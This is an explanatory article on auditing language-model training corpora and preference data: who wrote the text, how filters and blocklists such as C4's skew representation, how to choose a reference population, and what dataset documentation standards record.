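# Auditing training data: what a corpus contains and whose values it represents

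## What an audit of training data examines

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a collection of existing text, called its corpus. A large model's corpus contains billions of documents, far more than anyone could read. An audit of training data systematically examines the corpus to find out what it contains, who wrote it and which values it expresses. The auditor then assesses how closely the corpus reflects the people or principles that the model ought to learn from.

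Researchers also use "auditing" to mean testing whether particular documents were in a model's training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term this way, and its test looks at the probabilities that the model gives to the words in those documents. An audit of what a corpus contains starts from the text rather than from a model.

*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their training data, lists problems that audits of this second kind have found, including test questions in the training text, uneven quality across languages, and filters that disproportionately removed text associated with minority identities. The filters matter most for a study of values because they affect whose writing stays in the corpus.

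### How a model learns from a corpus

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable, which amounts to minimizing

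$$-\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in this formula separates a sentence that the developers admire from one that they deplore. A sermon and a threat of equal length contribute the same number of terms, so the shares of different kinds of text in the corpus (its composition) are one of the few handles that developers have on this stage.

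A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that received the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida and scraps of unrelated web text. A model that had gone through post-training replied in two tidy sentences. Post-training is the later work on smaller, chosen datasets that turns a model into an assistant, and three of its methods come up often:

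- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example requests paired with good answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores several of the model's own answers to one prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average.

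DPO trains on preference data, in which each pair of answers to the same prompt is labelled to show which one a person or a model judged better. Each label is a value judgement that an auditor can read directly, whereas pretraining text seldom has such labels.

One reason to audit the pretraining corpus, even though post-training comes later, is that post-training may mostly draw out what the pretrained model already contains. Lambert describes this view, though he thinks it fits light post-training better than the newest models, which spend a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. The boundary between the stages is also blurred. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. They pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion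 more, deliberately including instructions and worked reasoning. An auditor who examined only the first or only the last stage would miss some of the material that shaped the model.

### The public corpora

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and the usual source for public corpora is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and makes the archive available for free. Its November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages, or about 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Much of any crawl is spam, repeated text, and page elements such as menus and footers, so people who build corpora from it filter heavily.

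C4 is an early cleaned extract of Common Crawl that Google researchers made to train their T5 model. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted 365 million documents and 154 billion tokens in it. The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, combines web pages with books, scientific papers and code. By the same count, it has 211 million documents and 286 billion tokens, and more than 60% of the documents are duplicates because its makers repeated some sources on purpose. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, is a much larger filtered extract of Common Crawl. Dolma is a series of corpora from the Allen Institute, which trained Olmo 3 on the third version. Elazar and colleagues point out that the makers of such corpora typically describe how they built them but don't document the contents.

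Dolma 3 shows how much a corpus can differ from the web it came from. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filtering, which included removing documents not in English, left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They sorted these by topic and quality, trained many small models on different mixtures, and chose the proportions they predicted would give the best results on a set of test tasks. The chosen mixture had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does, and the highest-quality pages could appear up to seven times. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens in the final corpus, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

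The procedure set those proportions based on performance on tasks and did not consider the range of opinions in the text. The institute released both the pool of collected text and the mixture used to train the model, and an auditor who sampled the pool instead of the mixture would get the wrong proportions.

### What counts as a value

In an audit, a value is a judgement about what is good, right or important, whether a text expresses it or it guides a model's answer. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, uses a similarly broad definition, counting any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question, such as human wellbeing or factual accuracy. The definition includes the word "appears" because the researchers judged from the responses and made no claim about what lies inside the model. Someone auditing a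 corpus similarly has to judge from the text, without being sure what its writers valued.

A moral word in a text is weak evidence of the values the text expresses. For example, an encyclopedia entry on the history of blood feuds mentions revenge, a novel in which a man hunts down his brother's killer describes someone taking it, and a newspaper column arguing that the man was right endorses it. A keyword search for "revenge" would group the encyclopedia entry with the column, and would miss the novel if the word never appeared in it.

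Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) measured part of this problem in *The Moralization Corpus*. They searched seven kinds of German text, from parliamentary debates to court reports, for words from a dictionary of 3,000 terms that can signal morality. Annotators then decided whether each passage used a moral value to press a demand. A passage that attacks a mayor for ignoring child poverty and calls for politicians to be held to account does this, while one that merely reports that researchers collected data on child poverty does not. In most of the collection, only 18% of the passages pressed a demand. The figure was 45% in the portion set aside for testing, where experts rechecked the passages first marked as neutral. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to this recheck, which suggests that a single reading misses many endorsements. Nearly half of the demands were implicit,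 as when a writer notes that women still earn less than men although the constitution guarantees equality, and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

Description is harder to classify than the other two. A novelist may write at length about cruelty in order to condemn it, and how often people write about an act is a poor guide to how often it happens, a gap known as reporting bias. Counting descriptions of an act also can't show whether a model trained on many of them comes to treat the act as acceptable, which requires examining the model.

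### Precision and recall

Since nobody can read a whole corpus, auditors rely on classifiers, programs that sort documents into categories, and two numbers describe how well a classifier does. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sampled documents endorse revenge, and that a classifier flags 80 documents, 60 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong in the category, here 60/80, or 75%. Recall is the share of the category that the classifier found, here 60/100, or 60%. With TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms and FN for misses:

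$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

This classifier would put the prevalence of the category at 8% when the truth is 10%, which is fairly close because its misses and false alarms partly cancel. The same error rates would distort the estimate more if the category were rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents endorsed revenge, the classifier would find 6 of them and wrongly flag about 22 others. Precision would fall to 21%, and the estimate would be nearly three times the true prevalence.

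An audit can raise a false alarm by mistaking the mention of a claim for endorsement of it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on replies that repeat a hateful or false claim to rebut it. GPT-4, the best model in their test but now long out of date, mistook the repeated words for the writer's own in 20% of the rebuttals of hate speech and 23% of the rebuttals of misinformation. In an audit, this error would inflate the apparent support for whichever views attract the most rebuttals.

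### Learning norms from stories

People hoped that machines could learn values from text before today's assistants existed. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) argues for using stories. Writing values down as rules fails because there are endlessly many ways to go wrong. Learning by watching people is slow, and it is hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. A machine that learns by acting can do harm while it learns. Stories are plentiful, and their heroes often show the virtues that a culture prizes while their villains break its norms. But writers rarely state those norms, because they assume that readers know them.

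*Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, is a convenient exception. It shows two boys in the same everyday situation, where Gallant behaves properly and Goofus does not, so its sentences are already labelled. Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips of 1995 to 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and trained several classifiers on half of them. On the other half, the best classifier, built on Google's language model BERT, was right 90.8% of the time, against 61.4% for BERT without this training. Twenty human participants agreed with the strip's labels 81.8% of the time, but they were told to consider whether the behaviour was surprising, which is not quite the same as whether it was proper.

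The researchers also tested the classifiers on other stories. Without further training, the BERT classifier scored 74.1% on sentences from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plots for writers. The precision and recall in the paper imply that about three quarters of these sentences had the same label, so always giving that label would have scored about as well. But the classifier found 53.5% of the sentences with the rarer label, and 49.4% of those it flagged were right, about twice what random flagging would achieve. On summaries of science fiction plots, the best classifier scored 73.1%, compared with about 63% for always giving the more common label. Both tests left out many of the hard cases, because the researchers had removed overtly racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto* and dropped sentences on which their labellers disagreed.

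*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the corpus, which aims to identify the value each act upholds or violates. Three people labelled each of 400 examples using a list of 27 values. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because one act can fit several values. Some acts are hard to classify even as good or bad. The paper's classifier had trouble with a boy who has broken his father's camera but owns up and apologises, and a person might too. Detecting positive or negative sentiment is no substitute for moral labels, since a program that does this scored 62% on the strip, against 94% for the best classifier trained on it.

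These labels also reflect particular people's values. Frazier and colleagues say that their classifiers reflect American norms and that swapping the labels would produce a model with the opposite preferences. Most corpora have no such labels. A model trained only to predict the text of the strip practices predicting Goofus's conduct as much as Gallant's, so it can learn which boy to imitate only from the surrounding words or from later training.

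### The steps of an audit

The auditor of an ordinary corpus therefore has to supply the labels, and a standard to hold them against. Suppose the question is whether a corpus leans towards the death penalty. The work then goes in this order:

1. Choose a reference. This could be the adults of one country, everyone who will use the model, or a written principle. Choosing it before counting matters, because with enough candidates to pick from, one of them will probably match the corpus.
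2. Read the documentation. It may show where the text came from, when, in which languages and after what filtering. Some corpora have a datasheet, a structured description of this kind, and others have almost nothing.
3. Draw a sample of documents, in a way that lets the auditor generalise from it to the text that the model actually saw.
4. Label the sample, keeping articles that report an execution apart from those that argue for or against the practice. People do this, or a classifier whose precision and recall they have measured.
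5. Compare the shares with the reference. If 60% of the texts that take a side favour the death penalty, and 40% of the adults who take a side do, the corpus overrepresents that opinion by a factor of 1.5.
6. Check the effect on the model. A lopsided corpus may leave little trace after post-training, and a balanced one may still yield a lopsided model, so the auditor tests the model's answers or, where the budget allows, trains models on different mixtures and compares them.

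## Choosing the reference population and finding out who wrote the text

A corpus can only be representative *of* something, and people mean different things by the word. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace its history and find that people have used it for a typical case, a sample whose proportions match the population's, and broad coverage of every kind of member. These meanings can conflict. Equal amounts of text from Iceland and India would cover both countries well but would not reflect the sizes of their populations. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone", so an auditor has to name what the corpus is supposed to match.

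### Three references

An auditor of values can choose between three kinds of reference, and each rests on its own assumptions:

- **The distribution of views in a population.** The auditor compares the opinions in the corpus with those that, say, Brazilian adults hold, usually as surveys measure them. This assumes that the model ought to learn that population's views, and that a survey answer and a sentence on a web page express the same sort of thing.
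- **The frequency of events in the world.** The auditor compares how often texts mention an event, such as a murder, with how often it happens. This assumes that the model should learn an accurate picture of the world, and it leaves open whether any of the events are good.
- **A chosen moral standard.** The auditor checks the texts against a declaration of rights or a company's written principles. This assumes that somebody had the authority to choose the standard. Even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has critics who think it favours Western liberal values, as Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, point out.

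The same corpus can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Middletown* (1929), Helen and Robert Lynd's study of life in Muncie, Indiana, includes a questionnaire for schoolchildren, which Chasalow and Levy reproduce. In it, 66% of the boys marked as true the statement that the white race is the best race on earth. Suppose a corpus contained one essay by each boy surveyed, and 66% of the essays endorsed the statement. The corpus would match the boys' views exactly but fail any standard that includes racial equality. Event frequencies would be irrelevant, because the statement is a judgement rather than a report of an event. The 66% figure also depends on the choice of population, because the Lynds left out Black pupils' answers.

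### The overrepresentation ratio

Once the auditor has a reference, the comparison is a division. If a group or an opinion $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the corpus and a share $q_g$ of the reference, its overrepresentation ratio is

$$R_g = \frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

A ratio of 1 means that $g$ has the same share of the corpus as of the reference, 2 means that its share of the corpus is twice as large, and 0.5 means that it is half as large. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, use the same ratio to see which groups of people raise which topics with chatbots.

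The ratio depends heavily on the denominator. If a group makes up 10% of a population, 5% of its internet users and 4% of the authors in a corpus, its ratio is 0.4 against the population and 0.8 against internet users, so most of the loss happened before anyone collected any text. Each step between the population and the corpus multiplies the ratio by the group's share after the step divided by its share before it. Here the factors are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. A filter's factor is the fraction of the group's text it keeps divided by the fraction of all text it keeps.

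A ratio doesn't show how much text a group has in absolute terms. A group with 0.01% of the text in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's pretraining run, still has 590 million tokens. An auditor who reports only that the group's ratio is 0.1 may give the impression that the model was trained on almost no text by or about the group.

### Should a corpus match a population?

The usual argument for matching a population is that developers have no special authority over what everyone else should value. Chasalow and Levy separate this argument into two strands, legitimacy and knowledge. People have a claim to be heard in decisions that affect them, and people who share an experience know things about it that outsiders miss.

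Some experimental evidence supports the worry about leaving people out. Kirk and colleagues drew small groups from a sample of Americans, found the language model each group rated highest on average, and calculated how well the whole sample would have fared with that model. Groups of 100 men tended to choose worse models for the whole sample than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Smaller groups also did worse than larger ones.

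There are at least four objections. Majorities can be wrong, as most of the boys in Muncie were. People can also treat data about the past as a rule for the future. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard price for two thirds of the standard benefit, citing higher death rates in the 1870 census. The difference was real, so soon after slavery, but the insurers argued that it was permanent.

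Another objection is that minorities carry little weight, since a group that makes up 1% of the population gets 1% of the text. An average can also hide how such a group fares. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population at large than representative groups did, but non-white participants ended up worse off.

The last objection concerns models used all over the world. A national survey draws its sample from a sampling frame, a list of the population's members or their addresses, but humanity has no agreed frame. Even with a complete list of people, somebody would have to decide which of their characteristics the sample should match. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress of the whole world. One delegate could represent cattlemen, Uruguayans, men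 with red beards or people sitting in armchairs, and in the end only the world itself can serve as the congress.

Defenders of matching can treat the population's views as a default and let a few basic rights override them. This deals with the Muncie problem, although all the hard cases then depend on those rights. They could also ask people with good judgement instead of typical people. The US Department of Agriculture did something like this from the 1860s, estimating harvests from the reports of volunteers who were supposed to be unusually good judges of their neighbours' crops. By the 1920s the estimates had become inaccurate, partly because the neighbours misled the volunteers, and the department eventually moved to random sampling.

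Statisticians routinely sample more of a small group than its share of the population warrants, then use weights to restore the proportions when they calculate averages for the whole population. This works less well for a training corpus. The model learns from the extra text in full unless developers weight it back down, in which case the group has as little influence as before. Developers therefore have to choose between representing the group in proportion and giving it more emphasis, and an auditor can report which they chose.

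Pluralists question whether there should be a single target. Johnson and colleagues defend moral value pluralism, the view that several conflicting values can be legitimate without all being equally good. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists proposals for putting pluralism into practice. A model could adapt to each user or each country, developers could combine people's preferences with voting rules, or a model could vary its answers in proportion to how many people hold each view. One result from Kirk and colleagues favours pluralism. When Americans saw the most popular model's answers beside those of three other models, they picked the popular model's at most 45% of the time, so any single model would disappoint many people.

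For a model to express a view well when a user wants it, as pluralism requires, its corpus needs enough text from people who hold that view, whatever their share of the population. Someone still has to decide which views deserve this treatment, so the reference still depends on a chosen standard. The most an auditor can do about this is state the reference openly and, where possible, report the ratio against more than one reference.

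### From the population to the web

The members of any population the auditor picks do not contribute equally to the text, first because some have no internet access. In 2020–21, when developers were gathering web text for an earlier generation of models, about 98% of people in Northern Europe were online, compared with 29% of people in Africa, according to figures that Johnson and colleagues cite. If everyone online had written the same amount, an African's chance of appearing in the text would have been 0.3 times a Northern European's.

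Some people write more online than others, and most web content is in a few languages. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, report that only 38 of the world's more than 7,000 languages each make up over 0.1% of web content, and that about half of all websites are in English. They also asked GPT-4o, a now outdated model, to answer survey questions as a citizen of a given country. Across 21 country-language pairs, the amount of web content in the language accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy. The test measured what the model knew about people's values, which may differ from the values it expresses when it isn't asked to play a role.

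The best evidence on who writes English web pages comes from the pages where site owners describe themselves. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected such descriptions from 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl and paired each with another page from the same site. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among individuals, the most common jobs were in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media. Most sites whose country the researchers could identify were from the United States and the United Kingdom. The method misses everyone who writes on somebody else's site, such as people who post in forums or comment on news articles.

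The share of text written by organisations complicates any comparison between a corpus and a survey. A survey counts each adult once, whereas a company's website is written on the company's behalf, possibly by several people or an agency, and can run to thousands of pages. If most of a corpus is text of this kind, its authors are not even a skewed sample of any population of people.

### What a crawl collects

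Nobody has a full list of the web's pages, so it is hard to say what a crawl missed, and researchers describe what it collected instead. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* for C4, whose text comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They located the servers for 175,000 of its pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, with the world's second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. These figures exaggerate the gap, because a Nigerian business may well host its site on an American server.

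Some of the English in C4 was probably produced by translation software rather than written by a person. The website with the most text in the corpus is Google's patent archive, and more than a tenth of the patents come from offices that require filings in a language other than English. The text is also older than the corpus. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019 and the rest from earlier, so a survey of today's opinions would be the wrong reference for much of the text.

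### What filters keep

Most of the crawled text never reaches the model. Dodge and colleagues counted 1.4 trillion tokens in the English part of the 2019 snapshot and 156 billion in C4, or 11%. Newer pipelines are about as strict. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reproduced the filters of RefinedWeb, a widely copied web corpus, and 13% of the tokens remained. When filters keep so little, even a slight tendency to keep some kinds of page over others can change the composition a lot.

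Many developers filter web pages with a quality classifier. They pick text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, train a program to tell it from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that score highest. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt several of these filters and applied them to their 10.3 million sites. One filter imitated the classifier for OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, which used Wikipedia, books and pages Reddit users linked to as examples of good text. When the researchers kept only the top tenth of pages, they kept 38% of those by news correspondents, which multiplies the correspondents' ratio by 3.8. When they removed only the bottom tenth, they removed a third of the pages by home inspectors.

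Several of the filters also slightly favoured people in prestigious occupations. Similarly, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) had found that GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. But the filters did not always favour the powerful. They kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores.

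Programs that filter for English can also discard English text. One such program, CLD2, discarded pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed a looser test for English. Some of the discarded pages also had paragraphs in Chinese. Others were in English, but CLD2 misclassified them because they were full of names.

An auditor can't predict what a filtered corpus contains from the text the developers used as their example of quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such classifiers help by removing the worst pages, and that the remaining pages need not resemble the example text. A corpus filtered with Wikipedia as the example may therefore look little like Wikipedia. These studies also don't measure opinions. A news correspondent and a home inspector may agree about the death penalty, so a filter that favours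 one over the other may change the topics in a corpus without changing its values.

### The C4 blocklist and its successors

Filters for offensive content are more likely to affect values, because they act on text about sex, violence and identity. C4 excludes every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, including "sex". The list was originally meant to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search box. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this filter and compared the two versions. The filter had removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

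Only 31% of the removed documents fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read samples of the removed documents and found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

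They also estimated the dialect of each document with a program trained on tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. In the final C4 corpus, 0.07% of documents were in African American English. The paper's figures imply that the share was only about 0.11% before the blocklist, so the filter worsened an existing shortage. The program classifies standard English by Black authors as White-aligned, so the 0.07% is the share of documents in the dialect, not the share written by Black authors.

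Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists, but the practice has continued alongside others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reviewed 55 technical papers on language models and their data and found eight different strategies for removing harmful text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters, one of which was C4's word list, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. They collected the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged and looked at which groups the sentences mentioned:

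| Sentences that mention | Flagged by C4's word list |
|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% |
| Cisgender people (those who are not transgender) | 48.5% |
| Women | 61.4% |
| Men | 47.3% |

These percentages show that the word list accounts for more of the flags on some groups than on others. They don't measure how likely a filter is to remove a sentence about a transgender person from the web, because every sentence in the comparison had already set off at least one filter. The pattern also varies by filter. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people, because it has few words for transgender people. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier from the Dolma project flagged 8.1%.

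Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a piece of film criticism about a drag queen. The figure probably overstates how often filters err in general, since the researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them. It also reflects the judgement of only two people.

The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggest that low-quality text in pretraining data harms models surprisingly little. If that holds for the largest models, developers could loosen their filters and keep more of the text they now discard, although they would also keep more of the text that the filters are meant to catch.

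### How developers weight the sources

The training mixture still differs from the collected text, because developers sample some sources more heavily than others. GPT-3's mixture was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% English Wikipedia (the figures are rounded). Reddit users' tastes thus determined more than a fifth of the mixture. Over 93% of the training data was in English, according to Johnson and colleagues. Olmo 3's developers let the highest-rated pages appear up to seven times, which could multiply the ratio for the people who wrote those pages by up to seven relative to people whose pages appeared once.

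It would be useful to multiply all these factors together for one group, from the population to the final mixture, but we can't, because the existing figures describe different groups, years and corpora.

### Authors and the people they write about

Many audits of "who is in the data" count the people the text mentions. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) organises such audits around three questions. The first is who is in the data, which auditors answer by counting names, pronouns, identity terms or dialects. The second is what content is there, such as topics, sexual or violent material, and the places and dates the text came from. The third is how the people and the content are associated, for example whether words for one group tend to appear in documents about crime.

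They tried the framework on C4 and LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, in what they call toy demonstrations. C4 has about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. They could not count nonbinary pronouns because software can't reliably tell a singular "they" from a plural one. Terms for old age appeared only 110,000 times, often near words such as "dementia", "frail" and "wrinkles", and in documents about medicine, retirement and skin care.

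In LAION-400M, the main topics that accompanied "lesbian" were pornographic, whereas "transgender" appeared more with social issues and discrimination. "Heterosexuality" also appeared mostly with pornography, perhaps because few people use the word in ordinary captions. Removing the sexual content might delete nearly half of the mentions of some identities. The researchers suggest rebalancing the data afterwards, or tagging the sexual content instead of removing it, so that a model can learn to recognise it without producing it. C4's blocklist had the same problem, since much of what it removed about gay and lesbian people was sexual, but it also removed non-sexual text about them.

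None of these counts shows who wrote the text. A corpus could mention Muslims often and contain almost nothing by Muslims, and an auditor who counted mentions would conclude that they were well represented. Authorship matters for values because different authors write differently about the same people. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in the C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". The share of positive words was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times*, and there was no gap in articles from Al Jazeera, which is based in Qatar. These word counts are crude, since a sympathetic report about a war is full of negative words, but they suggest that how a corpus describes a group can depend on who wrote the text.

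An audit should give two ratios for a group, one for text by its members and one for text about them. The first is usually much harder to estimate, because writers describe themselves on only some sites, dialect is a poor guide to identity, and server location is a poor guide to nationality.

### The people who label preference data

Post-training has fewer contributors than pretraining, and developers choose them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this stage tends to repeat the web's skew by overrepresenting native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. Annotators' choices in preference data steer the model, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

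How much annotators' backgrounds matter depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who supply evidence the developers lack from annotators who have authority of their own. A diverse group is valuable as a source of evidence even if its proportions don't match the community's, because each kind of person may notice something others miss. Annotators with authority would instead have to resemble a "mini-legislature", chosen at random to represent the whole community.

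Two recent datasets record who the annotators were. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used the online platform Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked with language models about topics they chose, often controversial ones, and scored the answers. Prolific offered census-matched samples only for the United States and the United Kingdom, and even those were somewhat skewed. Participants overall were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

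Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They compare it with PRISM and with HH, an early dataset that the AI company Anthropic made to train helpful and harmless assistants:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
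| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | none | 2 | 5 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |

The balanced subsets of Community Alignment include 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators. The subsets don't match the countries' populations on education or region, so Zhang and colleagues avoid calling them representative.

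Recruiting the right people does not help if the answers they choose between are all similar. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate reply is secular, their choices can't show this difference. Zhang and colleagues tested how common this problem is. They wrote replies to express different values, asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose between them, and compared the choices with what 21 language models produced for the same prompts. The values came from two scales that researchers use to summarise the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern for security to self-expression.

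People in every country varied widely, but the models' English replies clustered at the secular and self-expressive end and matched only 41% of the people. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four replies from one model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security. When the researchers asked one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on such sets learned to favour whichever values the labels rewarded, while those trained on the usual sets, including PRISM's, barely changed. An auditor of preference data therefore has to examine the rejected answers as well as the annotators.

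Most preference datasets record too little about their annotators to allow even a basic check of who they were. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes drawing representative panels from a larger pool of annotators, much as some countries select juries. The researchers were able to try this on PRISM because it records each person's background in detail.

Matching the annotators to a population also assumes that their answers express views they actually hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research on people who answer questions they have no real opinion about. They examined two preference datasets, and when they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

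## Dataset documentation standards and what they tell an auditor

An auditor who wants to know who wrote or labelled a dataset usually starts with its makers' documentation. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standards for this documentation. Most are lists of questions or headings to fill in with prose, but a newer one consists of machine-readable fields.

### Datasheets

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it performs and what it is for. Their template for datasets has 57 questions in seven groups, each of which ends by inviting other comments:

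| Group | Questions | What the makers report |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | Why they made the dataset and who paid for it |
| Composition | 16 | What the dataset contains |
| Collection process | 12 | How and when they got the data, and whether the people concerned consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 4 | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
| Uses | 6 | Which tasks the dataset suits and which it doesn't |
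| Distribution | 7 | Licences and other restrictions |
| Maintenance | 8 | Who corrects errors and what happens to older versions |

The composition questions matter most to someone auditing content. They include questions about the total number of instances (items such as web pages), duplicates, confidential material, and content that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening". Three apply only to data that relates to people: whether the dataset identifies subpopulations such as age groups, whether a reader could identify individuals, and whether the data reveals sensitive facts such as religious beliefs or political opinions. Gebru and colleagues define "relates to people" broadly enough to include any text that people wrote.

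Only one of the 57 questions mentions representativeness, and it applies only if the makers took a sample: "Is the sample representative of the larger set". The larger set is whatever they sampled from, such as a web crawl. A corpus can match a crawl without matching any population of people, since the crawl itself doesn't. None of the questions is about which opinions the texts express or in what proportions.

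Gebru and colleagues intend the template partly to make dataset makers think about their work. They therefore advise makers to read most of the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and oppose automating the answers. When they tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams were less likely to answer the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections.

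### Data statements and data cards

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. A data statement has separate headings for the people who produced the text, called speakers even if they wrote it, and for the annotators who labelled it.

*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) gives a full example. Its dataset, XTREMESPEECH, contains 20,297 derogatory or more extreme passages from social media in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Its data statement lists the languages, including the two scripts in which Hindi appears, and describes the text as mostly informal, spontaneous posts from 2020 and 2021. The annotators were 13 accredited fact-checkers, eight women and five men, who were native speakers of the local languages. The entry on speaker demographics reports that none were recorded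 and that the speakers probably come from the four countries.

That last heading is hard to fill in for text collected from the web. Gebru and colleagues point out that people who scrape websites or social media often have no way to get demographic information about the writers.

Data cards are usually shorter than datasheets. Google released one with Open Images, a collection of labelled pictures, and Gebru and colleagues call it "a lightweight version of a datasheet". Hugging Face, which hosts a large repository of datasets, puts its own version, called a dataset card, on the page where users download the data.

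### Croissant

It is hard to search thousands of prose documents for, say, every corpus whose makers obtained consent. The Croissant format addresses this by putting the information in named fields. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 fields from version 1.1. Ten are basic, such as the dataset's name, creator, licence and language. The other 20 make up the responsible-AI extension and include fields for how and when the makers collected the data, how they annotated and processed it, and its intended uses and limitations.

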